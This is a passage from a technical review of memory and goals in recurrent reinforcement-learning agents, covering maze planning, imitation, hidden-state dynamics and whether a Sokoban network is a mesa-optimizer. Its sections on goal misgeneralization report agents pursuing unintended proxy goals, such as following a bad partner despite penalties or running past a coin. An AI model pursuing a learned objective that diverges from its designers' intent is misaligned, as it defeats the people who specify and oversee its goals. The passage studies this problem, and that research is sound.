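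These experiments changed the number of rollouts and the feedback from them, but not the stored location. A direct test would edit the hidden state until the network predicted the reward on a different square, and see whether the agent went there. Researchers could also give the rollouts a false target without changing the hidden state. If the agent went to the false target, the rollouts would be overriding its memory. If it still went to the correct location, the stored location would be guiding its moves directly.

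Another useful change would be to move the reward in the middle of an episode, which never happened in training. An agent that found the old square empty might search again, in which case the location was a belief about where reward could be found. It might instead keep returning to the empty square, which would be closer to a goal in the strict sense but might only show that the agent had never learned to give up a location.

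### People and rats in similar mazes

Jensen and colleagues also analysed 94 people who played the same game online. Like the agents, they went almost straight back to the reward after finding it once. The researchers estimated each person's thinking time by allowing for the reaction delay measured when the screen showed the best route. People thought longest before the first move of a trip and when they were far from the reward, which is also when the agents used the most rollouts.

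The researchers also made the agents follow each person's moves and recorded how likely they were to start a rollout at every square. This probability had a correlation of 0.186 with the person's thinking time, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation. Distance to the reward was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.272. When the researchers controlled for distance, the agents' correlation fell to 0.070. The agents and the people paused in broadly similar situations, but the agents' rollout probability adds little to what distance already predicts about individual pauses. People could play well after only reading instructions, while the agents needed millions of episodes.

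The researchers found a possible parallel to rollouts in recordings from three rats in a similar maze. When a rat stands still, neurons that track its location sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a route, which neuroscientists call replay. The rat's next step matched the first step of the replay 62% of the time when the replayed route reached the remembered reward, compared with 40% when it led elsewhere. On trips where the rat didn't know the location of the next reward, the difference was not significant. The recordings don't show that replay changes the rat's choice, because a rat that is already about to go the right way may also be more likely to replay the right route.

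### Learning an order from an expert

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), an agent learns its route from someone else. It moves through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and several coloured spheres, which it must visit in a particular cyclic order. The order and the spheres' positions change every episode. The agent gains 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. Because it may go round the cycle in either direction, five spheres give 12 possible cycles, and a random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

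During training, a scripted expert that follows the correct order appears and disappears at random. The agent can follow the expert while it is visible, but has to remember where to go once the expert disappears.

The memory is an LSTM with 512 units, and its output feeds both the policy and the estimate of future reward. The researchers also train this output to predict the expert's position relative to the agent, an extra objective they call the attention loss. The agent doesn't receive the expert's position directly, and it doesn't need this prediction after training.

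Bhoopchand and colleagues trained versions of the agent with one ingredient missing or changed.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Network of equal size without recurrence | Scores zero |
| No expert | Avoids the spheres and scores zero |
| No attention loss | Scores zero, with the expert as background noise |
| Expert always present | Learns to follow but not to remember |

The agent without recurrence scored nothing even with an expert to follow, so the LSTM must help with more than remembering a route after the expert leaves. That agent's result is therefore less informative about recall than it seems. The agent whose expert was always present is a better comparison, because it had an LSTM and could follow, and lacked only the experience of having to continue alone.

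The researchers' measure of imitation combines following and remembering:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. The three A values are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, is absent throughout, or leaves halfway. An agent that scores nothing alone, follows perfectly, and remembers nothing gets ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75. If it instead remembers perfectly, it gets 1. An agent that ignores the expert gets 0.

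### Recall after the expert leaves

To test how long the memory lasts, the researchers ran episodes of ten 900-step blocks, with the expert present only in the first. The best agent kept a good score for several blocks after the expert left, although its training episodes lasted only 1,800 steps. It could also recall routes demonstrated by a human player, though the researchers used recordings of only one person. The agent trained with an expert always present could not continue alone even in the first block after the expert left.

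In another test, the expert demonstrated a cycle in one direction in some episodes and in the opposite direction in others. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle that the agent completed went in the direction it had seen. Both directions earn the same reward, so the demonstration must have determined which way the agent went. The agent's position and direction of travel may have helped it keep going the same way, but they can't indicate the whole order of the spheres, so the LSTM must have stored much of the route.

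The LSTM could be storing a path across the landscape or the order of the colours, and Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. They suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves while keeping the order the same. An agent that had stored a path would go to the old positions, whereas one that had stored the order would find the spheres in their new places. The second outcome would be better evidence that the agent remembers destinations, because it would have had to replace its route. The maze agent similarly has to replace its route every time the program moves it to a new square.

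### Neurons tied to the expert and the spheres

Bhoopchand and colleagues also examined individual neurons in the LSTM. They trained a probe to detect from the memory state whether the expert was present, and picked out the neuron the probe weighted most heavily. This "social neuron" clearly indicates whether the expert is there. Probes were much less accurate on an agent trained without the attention loss, so the code for the expert's presence depends at least partly on an objective the designers added.

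They found a "goal neuron" by looking for large changes in activation over an episode. The name is misleading, because "goal" here means a coloured sphere. The neuron becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active while the agent is inside, regardless of whether an expert is present or the sphere earns a reward. A neuron that represented the next destination would have to become active before the agent arrived, and its activity would have to depend on which sphere came next.

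The researchers also report causal interventions, but they measured how these affected the probe's accuracy in detecting the expert. They did not edit either neuron to see whether the agent would change its route. The evidence that the agent uses its memory therefore comes from its behaviour after different demonstrations and from retraining it without certain components. A more direct test would be to run two episodes in the same landscape with different demonstrations, swap the LSTM states when the experts leave, and check whether each agent then follows the route the other one saw.

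### Following the wrong partner

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues paired an agent of this kind with a partner that visited the spheres in a very bad order and stayed for the whole episode. The agent, first described in the Cultural General Intelligence Team's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), followed the partner from sphere to sphere. Although it received each reward as part of its input, it did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

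Suppose the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the partner goes 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. None of the partner's steps connects neighbours in the correct cycle, so every step is wrong whichever direction the cycle runs. The first sphere always earns 1 point. Over ten spheres, an agent that follows this partner scores 1 − 9 = −8, while an agent with a good partner scores 10. An agent that stopped after the first sphere would keep its 1 point.

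This is an example of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues use the term when a trained system could achieve the intended goal in a new situation, but its behaviour there fits a different goal. In training, "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "follow your partner" led to the same behaviour because the partner was always right. With the bad partner, the two goals require different behaviour. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which doesn't count as goal misgeneralization because the agent was no longer competent.

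This can happen even when the designers specify the reward correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin.

 

In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes this mistake from the harm caused by rewarding the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues reproduced the result with an agent that had a 256-unit LSTM. When they put the coin in the middle of the level, the agent typically ran past it. It earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it probably collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

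The CoinRun agent has a memory, but it doesn't need it to head for the end of the level. That tendency is the same in every episode, so training can build it into the weights. The definition of goal misgeneralization allows for this, since it concerns behaviour and does not require the system to represent a goal.

### The habit of following and the remembered route

The imitating agent's tendency to follow a partner is also in its weights, so it is present at the start of every episode, before the agent has seen any demonstration. The particular route is in the LSTM's hidden state, because the order and the positions are new each time. Resetting that state after the expert left should erase the route, but the agent should still follow another expert if one appeared.

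The experiment by Shah and colleagues mainly tests the tendency stored in the weights. The agent's partner never leaves, so the agent can see whom to follow and doesn't need to remember a route. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe a case that involves memory. A bot demonstrated an incorrect route for half an episode and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating it alone. The evidence is a plot of a single episode, so it doesn't show how often this happens or how long it lasts.

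The agent kept to the incorrect route while losing points, which seems to meet the strict standard for a goal applied to the T-maze. But it may not have learned what the penalties meant. With five spheres, one penalty for going from 1 to 3 rules out the six cycles in which those spheres are neighbours, including the one the bot demonstrated. An agent that updated its beliefs correctly would abandon the demonstrated order after that penalty. This agent had trained with almost perfect experts, so it had little opportunity to learn that a demonstration could be wrong. The argument that meta-training produces ideal updating applies only to the kinds of episode that occur in training.

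The agent's estimate of future reward could help distinguish persistence from a false belief. If the estimate stays high while the penalties accumulate, the agent probably still treats the route as correct. If the estimate falls and the agent continues anyway, the agent has registered that the route is bad, and something other than expected reward keeps it on the route. Researchers would have to check that the estimate responds sensibly to penalties in other situations, since it too comes from training with good experts.

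Whether an agent keeps following a demonstrated route can depend on how it was trained. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained the agent in a small, empty world with four spheres, it first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to try different orders of visiting the spheres without the expert and keep the one that earned rewards. For larger worlds, the researchers adjusted the difficulty throughout training so that the agent kept learning from the expert. This second kind of training produced the agent that repeated the incorrect route.

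Both groups suggest training with a wider range of partners, including bad ones, so that the agent learns when to stop following. Such an agent could store the same route in its LSTM but drop it after one or two penalties. How long it keeps a route despite contrary evidence would then depend on its weights.

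## What happens to the hidden state when it is disturbed or never reset

The agent that learned a route from an expert could still follow it after the expert left, but the experiments did not measure what kept the agent on the route. A hidden state can stay stable because the network preserves it or because the agent's observations keep recreating it. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li and colleagues disturbed trained agents and tracked whether their hidden states recovered. The results show that the states are stable, but not how much of that stability comes from memory.

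### Agents whose memory outlasts the episode

Li and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs, and Mamba, a more recent recurrent design. Some agents crossed mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, seeing only the 3 × 3 block of squares around them. Others played Procgen games, which are arcade games with computer-generated levels, such as CoinRun. The researchers trained some agents with PPO, a standard gradient method, and others with evolution strategies, which try many random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score well.

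Each agent played several episodes in the same maze or level. After each episode, the program returned the agent to the start without resetting its hidden state, as is usual in meta-reinforcement learning. In maze training, however, the program may have reset the hidden state when the agent ran out of time. The paper's text describes the memory as kept in this case, but its pseudocode sets the hidden state to zero. If the pseudocode is right, the maze agents had less practice at recovering from misleading memories.

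After a few episodes, an agent usually found a good route and repeated it. Its hidden state then traced a closed loop in time with the episodes, returning each time to within about 0.00001 of where it started.

### Attractors and the gap between two runs

An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system returns to after a small disturbance. For example, a marble pushed away from the bottom of a bowl rolls back there. An attractor that forms a loop is called a limit cycle. A pendulum clock has one, because its pendulum settles back into the same swing after a small knock. Li and colleagues apply the idea of attractors to the agent and its world together, because the hidden state affects the agent's moves, and those moves affect what it observes next.

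To test whether the loops were attractors, the researchers ran each agent alongside a slightly disturbed copy and measured the distance δ between the two runs at every step. They then calculated the average log growth of that distance:

λ = (1/K) · Σ log( δ(k+1) / δ(k) ) = (1/K) · log( δ(K) / δ(0) )

K is the number of steps (1,000 in their tests). They divide by K − 1, which makes almost no difference. The distances in between cancel out, so only the first and last matter.

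Suppose two runs start 0.01 apart and are 0.0001 apart after 100 steps. Then λ = ln(0.01)/100 = −0.046, and the gap shrinks by about 4.5% per step. If they instead start 0.0001 apart and end 0.002 apart, λ = ln(20)/100 = 0.030, and the gap grows by about 3% per step, doubling every 23 steps.

The values for trained agents clustered below zero in all three reported settings: a GRU in mazes, and a GRU and Mamba in the game Jumper. Networks with random weights had values above zero. Some of the shrinkage may come from the program, which puts both copies of an agent back at the start when an episode ends. This probably happens more often with trained agents, because they reach the goal sooner.

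The negative values also suggest that the episodes set the timing of the loops. When a loop runs in continuous time without outside input, a nudge along it shifts the timing, and nothing corrects the shift. *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022) therefore associates limit cycles with a value of zero. An outside input can remove this neutral direction, as *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) explains for a trained network that receives a pulse, so we would expect negative values if the episodes set the timing. The values don't prove this, because a network that updates in discrete steps can also settle into a loop with negative values without outside input.

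### Recovery after a disturbance

Li and colleagues also disturbed either the world or the hidden state after an agent had settled into its loop. In most of the mazes and games they plot, the hidden state left the loop briefly and then returned to it. In two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, it wandered for much longer. These games have enemies or fish that move independently of the agent, so the agent's observations don't repeat as exactly. The slower recovery is some evidence that repeated observations help restore the state.

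Other recurrent agents recover less well. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) recorded trained agents playing simple video games, added noise to a single frame or shuffled the first few frames, and fed the altered recordings back to the networks. Either change could alter the agents' preferred actions far into the future. The shuffled frames were all ordinary ones, so the effect of shuffling must have come from the network's memory of their order. Early frames also influenced the agents' value estimates, even in games where the current frame shows everything relevant.

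The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues' agents repeated the same episode, which gave the hidden state another chance to return to its loop each time, while the altered recordings had no such repetition. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that unfamiliar observations could permanently harm a hidden state that is not regularly reset, and calls the effect understudied.

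### Why repeated episodes produce loops

Li and colleagues explain that the hidden state approaches the same loop from any starting point because episodes repeat and the network shrinks differences between hidden states. Once an agent repeats its route, every episode gives the network nearly the same sequence of observations. If each update multiplies the gap between two hidden states that receive the same observation by at most ρ, where ρ is less than 1, the gap shrinks to at most ρ^T of its original size over an episode of T steps. With ρ = 0.95 and T = 20, at most 36% of the gap remains after one episode and 0.6% after five.

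The proof applies only if the hidden state stays within a region where the network always shrinks differences between hidden states. The researchers checked one GRU agent at 50 consecutive steps and calculated that small disturbances should shrink at each step. This supports the explanation but is weaker than what the proof requires, because the calculation covers only one agent and leaves out the effect of its observations.

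Repeated input can make even an untrained network's activity loop. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied random networks whose activity is chaotic without input. A strong enough periodic input made the activity periodic.

### Memory or repeated input

A hidden state may recover from a disturbance even if the network could not keep any of its content without input. For example, a memory consisting of a single number h might follow the rule h ← 0.5h + o, where o is the input. If o is always 1, h settles at 2, and if something pushes it to 6, it moves back toward 2 through 4, 3 and 2.5. When the input stops, h falls from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the content is soon lost.

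The other memory follows the rule h ← tanh(3h), which needs no input. It has stable values at about 0.995 and −0.995, so it could store "left" or "right". If something pushes it from 0.995 to 0.5, it moves to 0.905 on the next step and 0.991 on the one after. Both memories recover from a push, but only this one could hold a cue while the agent crosses the blank corridor of a T-maze.

In *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020), Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues count how many stable responses a network has to the same input sequence. If there is one, the network eventually forgets its starting state, and its hidden state depends only on the input. If there are several, the hidden state can also depend on something that happened earlier. They prove that a strong enough input leaves only one response, so a network that can hold a cue while the input is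 weak may lose it when the input becomes strong. In *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021), giving networks many stable states before training helped them learn T-mazes, especially long ones.

Li and colleagues' agents seem to have several stable responses to the same observations. The researchers recorded the observations from one route, started a trained GRU from 100,000 random hidden states, and repeated the recording to it for 1,000 steps. The hidden states settled into many different loops, depending on where they started. Most loops gave the wrong actions, and only a few tight clusters gave the actions that would produce the recorded observations in a real run. In practice, an agent may never reach many of these random starting states.

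Transplanting a hidden state gives better evidence of memory. Agents that started a maze with an empty hidden state typically took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. Agents given the hidden state of one that had already settled in the same maze took about 50, so the time saved came from the transplanted state. Once an agent is on its route, the hidden state and the observations can maintain each other, because the hidden state produces the moves and the moves bring back the same observations.

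To tell whether the input or the network itself keeps the hidden state in its loop, researchers would have to withhold or change the input after the loop has formed. They could blank the agent's view for one episode and see whether the state continued around the loop. They could also replay observations from a different maze. If the state soon moved to that maze's loop, the input had been holding it in place, and if it stayed in the old loop, the network was preserving it. The replay is the better test because a blank view might disrupt the agent simply because it is unfamiliar.

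Recurrent agents that play Atari games differ widely in how much they rely on memory. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted such agents into small finite-state machines. In the Pong machine, each observation led to the same state whatever had come before, so the agent was not using its memory. The Bowling machine's actions did not depend on the screen. It went through an opening sequence of actions and then repeated a fixed loop. Blanking the screen should therefore ruin the Pong agent's play but not affect the Bowling agent's.

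The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing used both memory and observations, but responding to the observations may not have helped much. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) reports that agents for seven Atari games could ignore their observations entirely without losing performance. These versions of the games had no randomness, so a memorised sequence of actions always had the same result.

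### Similar routes have similar loops

Li and colleagues also compared the loops from different tasks. They converted each route into a map that was brightest along the agent's path and measured how much each pair of maps differed. These differences correlated with the distances between the centres of the corresponding loops, with coefficients of 0.95 for Mamba in mazes, 0.85 for Mamba in Jumper, and 0.75 for a GRU in Jumper.

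The agent used the parts of the hidden state most closely related to the route. It still settled in about 50 steps when the researchers transplanted only those parts and randomised the rest, but took about 250 again when they randomised those parts and kept the rest.

The matching geometry could still come partly from the input, because similar routes give similar observations, which would move even an untrained network through similar states. As a control, the researchers generated random hidden states that produced the same actions as the trained agent. These matched the routes much less well, but they did not come from a network that had received the observations, so the control does not rule out an effect of the input. A better control would replay the same observations to an untrained network, since random recurrent networks can preserve much of their input.

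### When the task changes but the memory remains

Li and colleagues did not change the maze partway through a run, so their experiments don't show how quickly a new loop replaces an old one. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with such changes. Its agents repeatedly searched a dark 8 × 8 room for a hidden key and then a door. Each training task lasted 500 steps in a single room. In the test, the agents ran for 4,000 steps without a reset, either in one room or in a new room every 500 steps.

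The researchers compared a GRU with an agent that keeps at most its last 32 observations and a short summary of everything earlier. It rewrites the summary every 32 steps. They also trained a version of this agent that starts each block of 32 steps with an empty summary. The table shows how many doors the agents reached per 500 steps.

| Agent | First room, starting with an empty memory | Same room, last 500 of 4,000 steps | Later new rooms, memory kept |
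|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| Rewritten summary | 29.1 | 46.0 | 9.4 |
| No carried summary | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The GRU's memory remained useful for eight times as long as any training task, but it hurt performance when the room changed. In a new room, the GRU reached 29.6 doors with an empty state and only 1.6 with a state carried over from earlier rooms. Resetting the state at each change would presumably have prevented most of this loss. The agent with the rewritten summary did better, but it recovered in only about a third of the new rooms.

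The scores don't show whether the GRU kept returning to the old key's location or had stopped searching properly. One clue comes from the agent with the summary. When the researchers replaced its summary with one from another room, it tended to go first to where the key had been in that room, and an outdated summary should have a similar effect. None of the agents had experienced a change of room in training, so they could not have learned when to give up a remembered location.

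Changing the task does not always reduce performance this much. In a second test, the agents had to reach a series of goals in a maze, and a new maze appeared every 1,000 steps. The GRU reached 19.1 goals per 500 steps when the maze stayed the same and 16.1 in the fourth maze when it changed. But the agent without a carried summary did about as well, at 19.2 and 17.9, so the GRU had gained little from its long-term memory.

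### How long carried content lasts

The hidden state can hold content only until the program resets it, and training determines whether keeping the content that long increases reward.

| Longest lifetime | Example | Training that makes it useful |
|---|---|---|
| One tick | An intermediate result in the DRC | Several ticks of computation for each action |
| One step | A route that the agent works out again at every step | Tasks in which the observation shows everything relevant |
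| One episode | The cue in a T-maze | Tasks in which a relevant fact disappears from view |
| A series of episodes | The location of a reward that stays in place | Reward added up over several episodes of the same task |
| Beyond a reset | Nothing in the hidden state | None, since only the weights carry over |

Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, compared an agent that carried its internal state from step to step throughout an episode with one that started from the same random vector at every step. Both versions could see the whole maze, including doors that opened and closed at random, and ran several rounds of computation before each move. Both reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, so carrying the state between steps was not necessary.

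Carrying the hidden state from one step to the next saved computation. In mazes with random layouts, the carried state began each step closer to its final value and settled faster. It moved farther when a door had changed, which is consistent with a stored route that needed revision, although new input would also change the state. The training signal did not pass from one step back to the previous one, so the network was not directly trained to store information for later. The carried state was still useful because the best route usually changes little between steps.

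Keeping the hidden state across several episodes is useful only if training rewards the agent for using the retained information later, as meta-reinforcement learning does. Papers use different names for the period between resets. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) calls it a "trial" made up of several episodes, while *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) calls it an "episode" made up of several trials.

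Resets can also show what information an agent needs to keep in its hidden state. If its behaviour soon returns to normal after a reset, the agent can rebuild what it had stored from its weights and new observations. The Sokoban agent returned to a better plan once researchers stopped editing its state, which suggests that it can do some of this rebuilding. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) describes a longer test on simulated robots that set the hidden state to zero at each of the first 100 steps of an episode. Comparison with normal runs indicated that the hidden state held crucial information.

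## Whether a stored plan is a goal of the network's own

A reset erases any route the Sokoban agent has stored, but the agent still pushes boxes towards targets in the next level, so whatever directs it must outlast its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network has learned an objective of its own and pursues it by planning. The same group had earlier looked for search inside the network and found little sign of it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because whether the network has an objective depends largely on what counts as one.

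### The definition of a mesa-optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer.

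Training selects networks by a base objective, which in Sokoban is the expected reward. A mesa-optimizer selects among its options by its own objective, called the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, so the two may favor the same behavior in training and different behavior later. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent could learn to seek either doors or red things, and nobody could tell which until it encountered a blue door.

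Behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what a perfect observer would infer from a system's behaviour. A bottle cap's behavioural objective may just be "behave like a bottle cap". The Sokoban agent's behavioural objective, "get the boxes onto the targets", is much more informative because it predicts what the agent does in levels it has never seen. To call the agent a mesa-optimizer, researchers also have to find the search and the objective inside it.

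This may not be the right thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Evan Hubinger later told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define, and described the paper's definition as very mechanistic. One alternative he mentioned is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, as it easily does for the Sokoban agent.

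### The claim about the Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work "answers, in the affirmative, the question of whether or not agentic mesa-optimizers exist", a claim they made in June 2025 and kept in the full text of the ICLR 2026 paper. The word "agentic" distinguishes the Sokoban network from an earlier candidate. Other researchers had argued that transformers, the networks behind language models, perform linear regression on the examples in their input, which is a kind of optimization but does not involve acting in an environment.

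Taufeeque and colleagues base their argument on the mechanism of path channels and plan-extension kernels. In an appendix, they argue that parts of the network correspond to four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of how actions change them, a heuristic for choosing what to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. They also note that the strength of a path does not reflect the penalty of 0.1 per step, and treat this as a harmless case of a learned objective that differs from the training reward.

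The ICLR text is inconsistent about the fourth component. In one passage, the researchers say only that path strengths "bear similarities" to a value function, and they list several differences. Shortly afterwards, they cite the network's "learned value function" to support the claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The abstract by Taufeeque and colleagues is more cautious, describing a "planning-like algorithm" without using the term "mesa-optimizer".

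### Competing routes

In their 2024 probe study, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the network revise its plans. In one level, it first planned to move a box down and to the right, and then the plan changed. But they found no sign of two plans present at once, which was one reason they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They added that it might be searching with a heuristic they had not tested, and that the rest of their evidence was compatible with search.

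The study of individual channels provided some of the missing evidence. It found two rival routes active at once before one suppressed the other. The earlier probes were not well suited to finding this because they assign a single direction to each square, and the two routes compete at the square they share.

This competition between directions developed during training, whereas Jensen and colleagues designed the rollouts in their maze agent. Taufeeque and colleagues examined saved copies of the network and found that the connections between directions were near zero for the first 10 million training steps, with a slight tendency for directions to reinforce one another. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, each direction reinforced itself and suppressed the others.

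However, the competing options are only individual directions, at most four per square. The researchers have not found any part of the network that compares one complete solution with another, but the definition does not require the options to be complete plans.

The Sokoban network extends routes from both ends and withdraws them from dead ends, so calling its computation "feature extraction" understates how much it resembles a search. A sceptic could argue for that label because extra ticks make the network deeper, which may just help it extract better features from the board. The ResNet lends this view some support, since it produces a similar map in a single pass. But depth does not rule out search, because any search with a fixed number of steps can be laid out as the layers of a network.

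### How the network scores a route

A conventional search would give each route a value, but Taufeeque and colleagues' probes did not find such values. Readings from single squares still explained 41.0% to 79.2% of the variance in the network's estimate of future reward, depending on the layer, so some information about value is available at individual squares.

The strength of activation along a path is the closest thing to a score, but it is a poor estimate of reward. The researchers could make the network choose a route of 13 squares over one of 7, even though the longer route incurs extra step penalties and delays the reward for finishing. Training discounts that reward by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a delay of six steps reduces it to 0.97⁶, or 83%, of its value.

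A mesa-objective can differ from the base objective, so a mismatch with the training reward does not count against the claim. But the choice reversed when the researchers started the network with one more square missing from the long route. This is harder to reconcile with the claim, because an objective that scored routes would have ranked them the same way however much of each was already drawn.

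The network does evaluate routes in a weaker sense. Some search algorithms, such as breadth-first search, never compare the values of finished plans. Breadth-first search explores outwards one step at a time and accepts the first route that passes a yes-or-no test for reaching the goal. The Sokoban network behaves rather like this, favouring a route that connects a box to a target and dropping one that runs into a wall. A yes-or-no test is a very simple objective function, and on that reading the network meets this part of the definition too.

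The time penalty also affects the network in other ways. Taufeeque and colleagues retrained it with an action for standing still, which carried a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1, while the penalty for moving was always 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agent did so, but the total number of steps it spent waiting or walking in circles stayed roughly constant. Training had adjusted the agent's habits to the penalty for waiting, so path strengths cannot be all that the network has learned about its reward.

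### Where the objective is represented

The last part of the definition requires the network to represent an objective explicitly. In a chess program, a programmer can replace the function that scores positions, and the same search will then select different moves. The Sokoban network has no known component like that. Filters in its encoder start paths at targets, its kernels favour straight lines, and its preference for short routes comes from the limited speed at which paths grow. Changing the sign of one number would not make the network prefer long routes.

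The output head explicitly estimates future reward, but the network does not appear to use this estimate to choose its plan. The target channels also explicitly represent where the targets are, but not what the agent should do about them.

Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". If an objective can be spread across the weights, there is a good case that the network is one. On a stricter reading, the evidence supports only a learned planner whose objective is built into the way it plans. The stricter reading fits the 2019 text better, so "planning-like algorithm" is the safer description.

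### Weights, observation or hidden state

The dispute over the label does not settle whether the agent's goal is held in the weights, the observation or the hidden state. Something in the network supports each possibility.

| Place | What the network has there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Filters that start paths at targets | Through every episode |
| Observation | The target squares in the image | As long as the image shows them |
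| Hidden state | Channels that mark targets, and routes that lead to them | Until overwritten or reset |

The simplest account combines the first two. The weights encode the rule that boxes belong on targets, which holds in every level, and the image shows where the targets are in the current level, so the network doesn't have to remember either fact. The ResNet carries no information from one step to the next and still solves most medium levels, which shows that this combination can be enough to pursue a goal without storing it in a hidden state.

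This account leads to a prediction similar to the red-door example. Each target is a red pixel in the Sokoban network's input. If researchers coloured an ordinary floor square red, the encoder filters should start a path there, and the agent might push a box to it for no reward. Editing the filters to respond to another colour should change the agent's destination in every level, whereas an edit to the hidden state would last only until the next reset.

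Two experiments seem to support this account over a goal in the hidden state, but neither is conclusive. In one, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the information about which target the agent would fill next, and the agent's action changed to match in about 5% of cases. They made these edits with the least accurate of the probes they tested for causal effects, so the edits may have missed the directions in activation space that matter. They later concluded that their probes put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The edits may also have had little effect because the network receives the image again at every tick and the box's stored route would still lead to the old target.

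A more basic problem is that the edit tried to change which target the agent would fill next, and that is part of its plan. Its goal, if it has one, is to fill all four targets, and this stays the same whichever comes next. We would have learned little about whether the hidden state held that goal even if the edit had worked perfectly.

In the other experiment, the agent usually formed a better plan once the researchers stopped forcing a poor one on it. This would be expected if the weights and the visible board held the goal, but the agent could also have restored its plan from the unedited part of the hidden state.

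A better test would hide the targets from the image once a plan had formed, then block the planned route with a wall. To find a new route to the right square, the agent would have to remember where the target was. Hiding the targets alone would not be enough, because the agent could finish the route it had already stored. As with the blind navigation agents, failure would be hard to interpret, because the network always saw the targets in training.

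### Hidden states that track value

The hidden state might also contain something between a plan and a goal, namely information about which changes in the situation would make things better or worse. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Neural Co-state Policies*, argue that the memory of an ideal recurrent agent should hold exactly this. They start from a result in control theory called Pontryagin's minimum principle. Suppose a physical system changes according to

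dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is its state, u the agent's control, f the way the system moves by itself and g the effect of the control. Costs build up at a rate q(x) + c(u). If V(x) is the lowest cost still to come from state x, the co-state λ = ∇V(x) measures how much that cost would rise or fall if x changed slightly in each direction. When the cost of control is quadratic, c(u) = uᵀRu, the best control is

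u = −½ R⁻¹ g(x)ᵀ λ

An agent that has λ and knows the effects of its controls can therefore act optimally without consulting its objective again. Leeftink and colleagues propose that the hidden state serves as λ and the output layer converts it into an action. They see this as compatible with the belief account, because the agent needs a belief to work out its situation, and λ is the part of that information that bears on its next action.

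The proposal is hard to test in simple systems, where the co-state λ is often a linear function of the state x and a linear probe cannot distinguish the two. The researchers used the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a nonlinear model of a firing neuron. The agent received only partial observations of the voltage and had to stop the oscillation. They calculated 500 optimal runs, trained agents on the same objective, and fitted a linear probe from the agents' hidden states to the optimal co-states. As a baseline, they fitted a linear model from the true state to the co-state, which explained 87.0% of the variance, and recalculated it for the states each agent visited. The table gives the percentage of variance the hidden state explained, with the difference from that recalculated baseline in brackets.

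| Network | Trained on reward only | Trained with the co-state loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 72.7 (−14.0) | 93.2 (+6.6) |
| GRU | 87.0 (+0.3) | 95.0 (+8.8) |
| minGRU | 88.5 (+2.4) | 91.5 (+5.5) |
| minLSTM | 86.4 (+0.3) | 92.0 (+6.0) |
| LRU | 86.5 (+0.8) | 86.7 (+3.3) |
| S6 | 90.9 (+4.9) | 92.0 (+6.0) |

The minGRU and minLSTM are simplified versions of the GRU and LSTM, while the LRU and S6 are newer recurrent designs. When trained on reward alone, only S6 clearly beat the baseline. The co-state loss is an extra training objective that pushes the hidden state to point in the same direction as the gradient of the agent's value estimate. When this loss was added, every network except the LRU clearly beat the baseline.

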